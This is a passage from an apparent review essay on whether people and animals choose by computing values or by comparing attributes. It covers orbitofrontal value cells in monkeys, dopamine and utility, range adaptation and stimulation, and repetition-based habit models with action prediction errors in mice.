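People's eye movements also depend on how the experimenter arranges the information. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) points out that rearranging the options on the screen can remove or reverse context effects. Its model produces all three effects if people spend more time comparing similar options. People who compare prices in one table may therefore use a different method in a shop, where each product has its own label.

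Looking from price to price is evidence against the simplest value-first account, in which a person finishes evaluating one option before turning to the next. But a buyer could also gather all the prices first and then work out a value for each car. And a buyer who reads about one car at a time could still compare its price with the last car's from memory. The priority heuristic predicts something more specific, the order in which people use the information about gambles. According to *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, people's eye movements did not match that order.

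### Values that drift

Drift diffusion models of choice usually assume that noise is independent from moment to moment. If people read fixed values from memory and this noise is added each time, two answers to the same question should agree equally often whether they are a minute or an hour apart. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) found that how often the answers agreed depended on the time between them.

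They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people first stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3. Each person then made 210 choices between two snacks while in a brain scanner. Every snack appeared seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When a pair appeared again, they were more likely to make the same choice if little time had passed.

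To measure the change, the researchers raised the value of a snack by a fixed amount whenever a person chose it and lowered the value of the rejected snack by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. Suppose a person prices crisps at $1.50 and chocolate at $1.60 but chooses the crisps. The new values are $1.68 and $1.42, so the person should now be more likely to choose the crisps than a snack worth $1.60. The new values predicted later choices and response times better than the original prices did, although the researchers had not used response times to calculate them.

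The updates fitted the choices better when they ran from the first choice to the last than when they ran in reverse. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the original prices may have been inaccurate and each choice just reveals more about a value that never changes. If that were true, the order of the updates shouldn't matter. The correct order also fitted better in a second set of data, but not in a third, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. The researchers don't know why the third set differs, though they suspect that the alternation affected how people valued the snacks.

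When people value a snack more after choosing it, the choice may not be the cause. Somebody who has just noticed a craving for salt will probably still want salt a few choices later. The researchers built a version of the drift diffusion model in which evidence about a snack partly carries over from one moment to the next, and from one choice to the next. In simulations, chosen snacks appeared to gain value and rejected ones to lose it, even though choosing had no effect of its own. They can't be certain whether the changes in real people happen during the decision or afterwards.

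The results are evidence against the idea that people store fixed values and read them with independent errors. People could still be using values of some kind, because in the researchers' own model every snack has a value at every moment. A comparison-only account could also explain the results, since a craving for salt may change which attribute a person compares. The results also support Birnbaum's objection to treating a person's repeated answers as independent, at least for snacks.

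Another possibility is that people tend to repeat their choices. If choosing crisps makes a person more likely to choose crisps again, their choices will look much as they would if crisps had gained value. *From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* describes a model in which memory traces of earlier choices influence later ones. The model's predictions held in two experiments with a game about rewards at different delays.

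## Value signals in the brain

Response times show that choices depend on graded quantities, but not whether those quantities belong to whole options. Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have looked in the brain for an answer, mostly by recording from single neurons in monkeys. Much of this work is on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Researchers measure how much of one reward an animal will give up for another, then check whether any neurons' firing rates vary with the values implied by these trade-offs.

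### Choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and is indifferent when there are three drops of apple. A drop of grape juice is then worth three drops of apple juice to this monkey. If value is proportional to amount, as the method assumes, we can express every offer in the same unit:

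| Offer | Value of grape | Value of apple | Choice | Value of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 grape or 1 apple | 9 | 1 | Grape | 9 |
| 2 grape or 1 apple | 6 | 1 | Grape | 6 |
| 1 grape or 1 apple | 3 | 1 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 4 apple | 3 | 4 | Apple | 4 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 3 | 6 | Apple | 6 |

The researchers found three groups of neurons. The activity of "offer value" cells followed the value of one particular juice, shown in one of the table's two value columns. "Chosen value" cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey picked, shown in the last column, and "taste" cells showed only which juice it was. A chosen value cell that fires faster for better rewards would fire faster for three drops of grape juice than for six drops of apple juice, so it can't be responding just to the amount of liquid.

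*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that these three quantities explained the recordings better than many others, including the total value on offer and the difference in value. The cells' activity also did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

An offer value cell for apple juice could be responding to the amount of juice rather than its value. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai therefore rely on later experiments with other trade-offs. Neurons in this area also responded to the delay before a reward, its probability and the effort needed to get it. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity varied with the value implied by these choices.

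### Changing the alternative

On the value-first account, an option's value should stay the same when the alternative changes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested this by offering monkeys three juices in pairs and mixing the pairs within a session. Cells that tracked the value of one juice responded to it the same way regardless of which other juice was offered.

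This property, called menu invariance, guarantees transitive choices if the monkeys always take the higher-valued option. But a pan balance also gives transitive results, and it compares two weights without measuring either one, so the recordings provide information that the monkeys' choices alone could not.

In *Neurobiology of Economic Choice* (2011), Padoa-Schioppa combined such findings into a simple version of the value-first account, in which the value of each good doesn't depend on which other goods are available.

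### Dopamine and the shape of utility

The juice experiments assume that two drops are worth twice as much as one. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) used gambles to measure how the value of juice changes with the amount, a method that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

The researchers gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a coin flip for these two amounts and a certain 0.76 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used a coin flip between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and one between 0.76 and 1.2 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.75. They repeated this to obtain a utility curve for each of two monkeys. Each curve steepened at first, ran straight in the middle and flattened towards the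 end. Consistent with this shape, the monkeys took risks with small amounts and avoided them with large ones. The curves predicted how the monkeys valued 12 new gambles better than the average amount of juice in each gamble did.

The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons, which respond to reward prediction errors, while the monkeys received juice without choosing. Three cues announced different coin flips:

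| Coin flip | Better result, compared with the average | Slope of the utility curve | Size of the response to the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | +0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | +0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | +0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The response sizes are standardised differences from the neurons' normal activity. If dopamine neurons responded only to the amount of juice, all three responses would be about the same. A ranking of the six amounts would also predict similar responses, since the better result is one rank above the worse in every coin flip. The responses instead followed marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice.

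A separate measurement, which involved no choices, agreed with the usual utility scale. This agreement is valuable because choices between gambles alone can't show which numbers a brain uses. But the measurement tested the utility curve at only three points, so somewhat different curves would fit too. When the juice was less than expected, the neurons as a group showed no significant relation to utility. This may be a limit of the measurement, because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and so have little room to slow down.

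Stauffer and colleagues also checked whether the curve depended on the range of rewards by measuring it between 0 and 0.5 ml. They found only the part that gets steeper, not a compressed copy of the whole curve. This counts against the idea that the monkeys judged each amount only by its position among the others on offer. The result doesn't show that monkeys use a dopamine signal when they choose, since the neurons were responding to juice that had already arrived.

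### Combining probability and amount before the comparison

In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (2026), Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo looked for value signals at an earlier stage. They studied the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe that is connected to the orbitofrontal cortex. They showed two monkeys two options, one after the other, so they could record the response to the first before the monkeys saw the second.

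The continuity axiom implies an indifference point, which here is the probability of reward at which a monkey finds a gamble and a fixed alternative equally attractive. The researchers found this point from the monkeys' choices. They also calculated the probability at which each neuron responded equally to both options. If a monkey is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of reward, a neuron that follows the monkey's valuation should also respond equally to both options at 60%.

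Of 233 neurons, 28 responded to both the probability and the amount of the first option. In 16 of these, the neuron's indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's across different sets of options. The neural and behavioural indifference points differed by less than one percentage point on average, but individual estimates were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

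These neurons meet one requirement of the value-first account, since they combined two attributes of a single option before the monkey could compare it with another. But the test doesn't show that their activity is a cardinal scale, because any numbers that preserve a ranking with ties will also be equal for two equally good options. Most neurons in the sample did not combine the attributes. In the same period, 24 responded only to probability and 48 only to amount.

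### A common scale in people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list experiments in which people weighed money against food, risk or delay, and probability against the number of electric shocks. In one set of hypothetical choices, people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. In essentially all the experiments, activity in the middle or inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex varied with subjective value.

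*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes a similar result from an auction. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region, followed how much people were willing to pay for foods. Many neuroeconomists interpret such findings as evidence of a common currency, a single scale on which the brain can compare a sandwich with money or an afternoon off.

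The experiments show that value-related activity for very different goods occurs in roughly the same place, but they don't show that one group of neurons values them all on one scale. Each measurement combines the activity of very many neurons, so separate, neighboring groups for food and money could look like a common currency. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also point out that imaging studies often find value signals closer to the midline of the brain than recordings in monkeys do. They can't fully explain the discrepancy, and they warn that the signals near the midline may partly reflect bodily responses to reward.

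### Other explanations for the same signals

Hayden and Niv accept that activity in many parts of the brain correlates with value, but argue that this doesn't establish that the brain computes value. They point out that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value. A large reward also attracts attention, raises arousal and makes an animal move more vigorously. In 2014, John O'Doherty reviewed how hard it is to separate these effects from value. Experimenters can adjust for some of them, such as licking, but they can't fully control a monkey's attention to things it isn't looking at. Elaborate controls can also make a task so unnatural that the results no longer apply to ordinary choices.

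This objection is stronger against some signals than others. General arousal should rise when more of either juice is offered, so it can't easily explain a cell that responds only to the amount of apple juice, though attention to that juice could. Arousal more easily explains chosen value cells, because an animal may well be more excited when about to get a better reward.

Hayden and Niv also suggest that some apparent value cells may only signal which option is present. Suppose a neuron responds to each of three juices at a different rate, for reasons unrelated to how good they are. The rates can fall in six orders. In one, the neuron fires fastest for the best juice and slowest for the worst, and in another the order is reversed. A third of such neurons would therefore look like value cells by chance. With four options the share falls to a twelfth, and with six options to one in 360. This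 makes the suggestion plausible for experiments with few rewards, but it can't easily account for activity that follows value across a long list of offers.

Another difficulty comes from experiments that change people's preferences without changing the rewards. People can come to prefer an item after an experimenter repeatedly directs their attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes too. Hayden and Niv take this to suggest that the activity tracks preference rather than economic worth. To prove that a neuron tracks worth, researchers would need cases in which worth and preference differ, but they can measure worth only through preferences. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

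A defender of computed values could reply that training made the item more valuable to the person. This is reasonable if "value" means whatever graded quantity leads to a choice, and it is still a claim about mechanism. But the defender can then no longer hold that the quantity measures only how good the item is for the person.

As an alternative, Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn policies directly, without storing a value for each option. They also describe how bees choose a new home. About 20 features of a site matter to the swarm, such as its size and safety from predators, but each scout checks only three or four, and only roughly. Scouts signal more strongly for better sites and recruit others, until enough bees support one site. The bees' signals correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee has worked out the full value of any of them.

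The example shows that a group can make good decisions without a full valuation anywhere. But a scout still reports a rough overall assessment of one site, which is closer to a noisy value than to a direct comparison. The example therefore supports Hayden and Niv's doubts about a precise universal scale more than it supports the comparison-only account.

They suggest a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a cardinal scale, two 0.05 ml offers of juice given together should produce the same activity as one 0.1 ml offer, even if the monkey has never seen that combination. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had tried this. A neuron that only predicted the total amount of juice would also pass, so a convincing version would have to combine different kinds of reward.

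### Responses that change with the range

In an experiment that Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz published in 1999, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a response already contains the result of a comparison and so can't be the value used to make that comparison.

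Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the result to range adaptation, in which neurons adjust their sensitivity to the rewards currently available. Suppose a cell fires at up to 20 spikes per second. If grape juice offers range in value from 0 to 10, each unit of value adds 2 spikes per second, but if they range from 0 to 5, each unit adds 4. Full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials. This delay could reconcile the experiments, because Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for many trials, whereas Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed their pairs.

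Rescaling of this kind preserves the relative sizes of differences, as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, while ranking loses them. If three rewards are worth 1, 2 and 10, a neuron that follows their ranks should respond to the middle one halfway between its responses to the other two, while a neuron that adapts to the range should respond only about 11% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that firing rates in the orbitofrontal cortex rise or fall linearly with value, which favours adaptation to range.

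But with adaptation, a monkey that simply compared firing rates would sometimes choose the worse offer. Suppose apple juice offers are worth at most 2 and grape juice offers at most 10, and the cells for each juice go from 0 to 20 spikes per second across that juice's range. An apple offer worth 2 then produces 20 spikes per second, while a grape offer worth 5 produces only 10. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't alter monkeys' preferences in this way, so some later stage of the decision must correct for adaptation.

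Glimcher (2022) considers a related mechanism, divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides the response to each option by the combined activity for all of them. In a simple version, options worth 6 and 4 produce responses of 0.6 and 0.4. If we add a third option worth 10, these fall to 0.3 and 0.2. The order stays the same, but the difference halves, so noise more often leads to the wrong choice between the original two. Glimcher argues that normalisation saves energy by conveying more information per spike, and that some of people's inconsistent choices are a side effect.

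If the brain corrects completely for the range, its values can be stable even though the responses of individual neurons are not. If it doesn't, values depend on context, as in the theories that Vlaev and colleagues place between stable values and pure comparison. Hayden and Niv's strict definition excludes such values, but they are still numbers assigned to whole options, which a comparison-only account does not allow.

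### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence for comparison. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. Each drink was shown as two bars, one for each attribute, so the researchers could track which attribute a monkey was looking at.

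A taller bar meant a better drink in some colours and a worse one in others. Opposite rules should make two bars harder to compare or combine. In choices where one drink was better in both sweetness and probability, the monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too. They made no more mistakes than usual when only the two bars of the same drink followed opposite rules. This suggests that they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

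The researchers recorded from 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. At any time, only about 10% combined the two attributes of the drink the monkey chose, and almost none combined those of the drink it rejected. Between 20% and 30% responded to just one attribute. When a monkey looked at the bar showing one drink's sweetness, neurons tended to fire faster the sweeter that drink was, and slower the sweeter the other drink was. When it looked at the other drink's sweetness bar, the pattern reversed within about a fifth of a second.

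The monkeys' choices fitted a rule in which sweetness and probability add up. Tversky proved that comparing attributes and comparing totals lead to the same choices under such a rule. The choices alone therefore cannot show which method the monkeys used, but the recordings help to tell the two apart. The recordings also suggest that the monkeys did not just count the attributes on which each drink was better, because the neurons responded to how much sweeter a drink was.

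Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, considers the study a challenge to the field's central dogma that evaluation comes before comparison. He suggests that bringing all the information about an option together in one place may be harder for a brain than it looks. But he acknowledges that if the brain compares first, it must still combine the comparisons when one drink is sweeter and the other is more likely to arrive, and nobody has identified that step.

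The display may have encouraged the monkeys to compare attributes, since it showed each one separately and all at once. Perkins and Rich mention another experiment in which monkeys saw the attributes one at a time. When both attributes of the same option came first, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to combine them. Grabenhorst and colleagues also presented complete options in turn and found some combined signals, though in the amygdala. Monkeys may evaluate a whole option when they have nothing to compare it with yet, and compare attributes when they can see both options. Perkins and Rich leave open what happens when options share no attributes, and they note that the evidence for comparing whole values is better in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

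### Value as a product of the network

A brain can compute values without a separate value centre. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) presents an artificial neural network that makes economic choices. Some of its units represent the value of each offer, others the value of the chosen offer, and others the choice itself, like the groups of cells in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. In such a network, a unit's activity tracks value because of how the connections weight and combine its inputs.

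This answers part of Hayden and Niv's argument. They object to the assumption that some neurons serve only to represent value, because most neurons in the region respond to several things at once. But such neurons can still compute value together, along with other quantities. This also makes sense of Hayden's observation that researchers have found value signals in nearly every part of the brain. However, a network can also learn to choose well without any unit that tracks the value of a whole option, so a working model shows that computed values are possible but doesn't show that monkeys have them.

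Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, addressed the problem of mixed responses in mice. Their earlier analysis assumed that each neuron follows a single quantity, and it suggested that values compete in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex. When they allowed each neuron to follow several quantities, the organisation of the layers looked much the same. Their account of the circuit therefore depends less on sorting neurons into neat groups. Attention or arousal could still be among the quantities the neurons follow.

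### Damaging and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Recordings can show that a brain area contains information about value, but not that the animal uses it. If an animal needs the area to choose, damaging or silencing it should change the animal's choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex still have normal basic food preferences but are much less likely to avoid a food after eating their fill of it. The area seems to matter more for updating preferences than for having them, although Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret the result as a failure to compute values.

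In one study, people with orbitofrontal damage chose between combinations of foods. Their choices formed cycles more often than other people's. Losing the ability to compute values could explain this, but so could more frequent slips. The injuries were also large, so the study can't show which part of the orbitofrontal cortex was responsible.

Experiments in rodents have produced conflicting results. Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats could still make economic choices between foods after the researchers silenced the medial orbitofrontal cortex. Reviewers of the paper questioned how much a null result could show. The method may leave enough neurons working, or another area may take over. Well-trained rats may also rely on a learned policy for familiar offers. The finding is still evidence that this area is not always necessary for economic choice,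 but it is of little help in determining whether rats compute values elsewhere in the brain.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports a large effect from silencing a different part, the lateral orbital area, in mice choosing between juices. The rate at which the mice traded one juice for another shifted erratically, and their choices became less consistent. The mice evidently needed this area for the task, but silencing an area that compares attributes could disrupt choices just as much as silencing one that computes values.

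### Stimulating it

Stimulation allows a more specific test, because researchers can predict which way choices should shift. In a 2020 study, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues applied small electric currents to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. The cells representing the two juices lie close together, so a current excites both groups. If the current raised the value of both juices equally, the monkeys' choices would hardly change.

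Range adaptation, however, predicts that stimulation will shift choices towards the juice with the larger range of values. In the earlier example, apple offers are worth up to 2, grape offers up to 10, and both sets of cells fire at up to 20 spikes per second. An extra 2 spikes per second in each set therefore adds 0.2 to the value of the apple juice and 1 to the value of the grape juice, so the monkey should choose grape more often. Weak stimulation did shift choices in the predicted direction, while stronger currents made choices less consistent.

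A general disturbance could explain the effect of the stronger currents, but it wouldn't obviously favour the juice with the larger range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that monkeys use graded signals in this area to choose. It also suggests that the correction for range happens after the stage the current affects, since otherwise the same extra activity would not have added more value to one juice than to the other.

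A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing their values. A change in value shifts the rate at which a monkey trades one juice for the other, while a disrupted comparison makes its choices less consistent around the same rate. Orbitofrontal activity therefore seems to contribute to the comparison as well as to the values being compared.

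Neither experiment shows whether those values belong to whole options. The juices differed only in kind and amount, so the monkey could have chosen using a separate scale for the amount of each juice, provided it could weigh one against the other. Stimulation during Perkins and Rich's task could test this. If the current raises the value of a whole drink, widening the range of sweetness should change the current's effect whichever bar the monkey is looking at. If the current acts on a comparison of sweetness, and sweetness signals also adapt to their range, the change should appear mainly when the monkey is looking at a sweetness bar.

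## Laboratory studies of habit

The monkeys in the juice experiments had made the same kinds of choice many times, and a practised animal may choose out of habit, without evaluating or comparing anything. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because a person or animal has often made it there before, and it is slow to change when its outcome loses value. Psychologists disagree about what the brain stores when a habit forms. It could be a number for how much reward the action has brought, or a link between the situation and the action with no value attached.

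### Making a reward unwanted

The standard test for habit is outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Christopher Adams, who taught rats to press a lever for food. He then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats came to dislike the food. Finally, he let them press the lever again but supplied no food.

Withholding the food keeps the rats from learning anything new about it during the test. They had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so they could work out that pressing was now pointless only by combining the fact that the lever produced this food with the fact that the food was now unpleasant. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with much more training kept pressing. Experimenters have repeated this result many times, according to Keramati and colleagues (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy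 Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. In a related test, contingency degradation, the experimenter supplies food whether or not the animal presses, and checks whether it presses less.

Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies animals still took a reward's devaluation into account after extensive training. In one classic example, rats learned two actions that each earned a different food.

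Failing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal has a habit either. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that a rat might keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten what the lever does, or can't connect what it knows with what it wants. Experimenters usually infer a habit from finding no difference between a devalued group and a control group, but a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. Balleine and Dezfouli add that insensitivity to devaluation appears only while the experimenter withholds the food; if the lever delivers the disliked food, even extensively trained rats soon stop pressing.

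### Habit as a cached value

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that habits depend on cached values, the stored estimates of reward described earlier. Suppose a rat's cached value for pressing the lever is 0.9 and its learning rate is 0.1. Making the food unpleasant doesn't change this value until the rat presses again. If the lever gives no food during the test, each press lowers the value by a tenth, to 0.81 and then 0.73, so the rat gives up slowly. If the lever delivers the disliked food, counted as a reward of −1, the value falls to 0.71 and then 0.54, so the rat gives up sooner.

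Cached values alone don't explain why moderately trained rats immediately press less. The theory therefore includes a second system, which plans by working out what each action leads to and how good that result is now. Researchers call this planning model-based, and learning that relies only on cached values model-free. In Balleine and Dezfouli's description of the theory, the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the choice. Cached values become more reliable with practice, so the model-free system should gradually take over.

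Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, doubt that habits are cached values. Experimenters can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more responsive to its goals by inactivating different parts of the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Habits and goal-directed actions therefore seem to depend on separate circuits. But cached values and plans involve largely the same circuits, mostly those that goal-directed actions need.

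Differences between people also fit the cached-value account poorly. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports two experiments in which people who planned less while learning were more likely to keep working for a devalued reward. If cached values produce habits, people who relied more on cached values should also have been more likely to keep working for it, but the researchers found no evidence that they were.

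### Habit as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned an older idea about habits into a computational model. Each time an animal takes an action in some situation, the link between the situation and the action gets stronger, whatever the reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, write a rule of this kind in two steps:

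action prediction error = action taken − link strength

new link strength = old link strength + learning rate × action prediction error

The action taken counts as 1, so the error is large when an action is unusual for the situation and shrinks towards zero as the action becomes routine. The rule has the same form as the one for cached values, but with the action in place of the reward.

Suppose a rat presses a lever three times and gets food only the first time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both quantities starting at zero, the two rules give different results:

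| Press | Food | Action prediction error | New link strength | Reward prediction error | New cached value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | No | 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 0.81 | 0.271 | −0.09 | 0.081 |

The link strengthens with each press even without food, while the cached value falls. The link's strength after n presses is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.41 after five presses and more than 0.99 after 50.

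A learner with only this rule would have no reason to prefer food to nothing, so Miller and his colleagues combine it with a goal-directed system that does compute values. A weighted combination of the two determines each choice, and the weight shifts towards habit as the links get stronger. The habit system learns from every action, including those produced by the goal-directed system, so an action that an animal first takes to get food can later become a habit.

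We can see how this reproduces the devaluation results by giving each press a score:

score = habit weight × link strength + (1 − habit weight) × current value of food

Suppose the food is worth 1 before devaluation and 0 afterwards. After brief training, the link strength might be 0.4 and the habit weight 0.2. Devaluation then lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.08, and the rat almost stops pressing. After long training, with a link strength of 1 and a habit weight of 0.8, the score falls only from 1 to 0.8. The goal-directed system gives the devalued food a value of 0 in both cases, so the rat has not misjudged it.

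Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also simulated a reversal. Action A initially earned a reward half the time and action B never did, then the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon valued B more. The habit system kept favouring A until much later, when B had become the more consistent choice. *Habits without values* reports that the model also reproduces insensitivity to contingency degradation and the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices in laboratory tasks.

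The evidence in these cases comes from simulated learners, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains. These simulations show that repetition could produce the known results, but cached values could also produce the devaluation results. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that on both accounts people respond to the past instead of to their current goals. To separate the accounts, researchers have to vary how often someone takes an action independently of how much reward it brings. Both accounts could also be partly right, and *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, by Pauli and colleagues, presents habit strength as the combined result of repetition and reward learning.

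If habits do form by repetition, choice frequencies can mislead us about what people value. Suppose a commuter takes the bus instead of the train on 90% of mornings, purely because the bus stop triggers a familiar routine. A logistic model of these choices would assign the bus 2.2 more units of utility than the train. This difference might predict next week's journeys well, but it would measure only the strength of the habit.

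### A dopamine signal for actions

Greenstreet and colleagues looked for action prediction errors in the brains of mice. A thirsty mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which set off a half-second burst of overlapping tones. If the tones were mostly low, the mouse could get water from a port on one side, and if they were mostly high, from the port on the other side.

The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Well-trained mice performed worse when this area was silenced with a drug, but not when another part, the dorsomedial striatum, was silenced. Mice also learned more slowly and reached a lower peak accuracy if, before training, the researchers had destroyed the tail or only the dopamine neurons that connect to it.

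The team then used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine while the mice learned. In the ventral striatum, a region further forward, dopamine rose when a mouse got water and dipped when it did not, as we would expect from a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned away from the side of the brain that the researchers were recording. The same happened when mice turned while exploring an open arena. Sounds alone produced no significant response.

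The signal became smaller as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not explain the decline. A signal that only registered movement should stay the same as long as the movement does. The signal was also smaller on average when a mouse had made the same turn the last time it heard the sound. After training, the researchers replaced one of the sounds with white noise, so the mice had to make a familiar turn in response to an unfamiliar sound, and the signal grew again. In the ventral striatum, the response to the new sound was smaller than the response to the old one, which fits the idea that the mice did not yet expect the new sound to lead to a reward.

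Changing the reward made no significant difference to dopamine in the tail of the striatum. In one experiment, the mice got 6 microlitres of water instead of the usual 2 on some trials, and none on others. In another, one port began to give 6 microlitres on every correct trial. Dopamine in the ventral striatum changed in both experiments, as expected of a reward prediction error signal.

This result depends partly on the team's decision to exclude eight mice whose recordings responded to reward. They did so because earlier studies had found no such responses in the tail, which could have biased the sample towards the expected answer. However, they examined the brains of six of these mice and found that the recording fibre had missed the tail in all six.

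### Making mice repeat themselves

To test whether the signal teaches the mice anything, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain. They did this while a mouse was at the central port and the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice developed a bias towards that turn. They showed no such bias on the individual trials with stimulation, so the bias came from learning and not from the light directly pushing them to one side.

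The mice do not seem to have learned that the turn was rewarding. The same stimulation had no significant effect when it came after the turn, at the side port where the mice got their water. The mice also did not come to prefer a place where they received it. When they could choose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum biased them towards the stimulated port, but stimulating the tail of the striatum did not.

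Natural variation in dopamine supports the same conclusion. In four mice, after a trial with a larger response in the tail of the striatum, the mouse was more likely to repeat its choice on the next trial. In six mice, larger responses also came before movements that followed a more similar path. These samples are small, but the results agree with those of the stimulation experiments, which used up to ten mice.

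### Two systems that learn together

Greenstreet and colleagues built a model with two controllers to work out what a system that only repeats past actions could contribute. One controller learns from reward prediction errors, and the other, the repetition controller, learns from action prediction errors. The repetition controller can't learn the task on its own because a simulated mouse starts by turning left and right at random. The controller therefore strengthens both turns for both sounds, and the mouse keeps choosing at random.

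The reward controller can learn the task alone, but it learns faster with the repetition controller. At first, only the reward controller makes progress. Once it turns the mouse left more often than right for the high sound, the repetition controller strengthens the left turn more than the right, which adds to the preference. This matches the experiments in which mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned the task, but slowly.

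The model also predicts that control moves from one system to the other. The researchers tested this prediction by silencing neurons in the tail at different stages of training. Silencing had no significant effect on the mice's choices early on, but its effect began to grow consistently once they chose correctly on more than about 65% of trials. In the model, control moves because the reward controller's links between sounds and turns fade when rewards become predictable. The team based this assumption on earlier research on the striatum. Other models use a separate arbiter that selects which system is in control, and Balleine and Dezfouli say it is unknown whether the brain has one.

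The repetition controller forms its links without using value, but a strong link usually points to an action that has been worthwhile, because a mouse originally makes the turn to get water. Like the policy weights in the earlier juice example, the link doesn't record how worthwhile the action was. A turn that always earns 6 microlitres and one that always earns 2 end up with equally strong links.

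Such links may be useful because they are stable. Greenstreet and colleagues cite research on the corresponding brain area in primates, where similar associations lasted for more than 100 days without reinforcement. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, suggest another advantage. In their model, a learner has a flexible policy for the task at hand and a simple default policy that summarises what usually works. The learner maximises

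reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure from the default)

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. Learners trained in this way found solutions to new, related tasks faster than learners without the penalty. In one simulation, a learner moved through a grid to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. When the researchers removed the flexible policy, it ignored the cue and always went to the goal that had been more common in training. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex make similar mistakes, often heading for familiar places instead of where they were asked to go.

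### What the mouse experiments leave open

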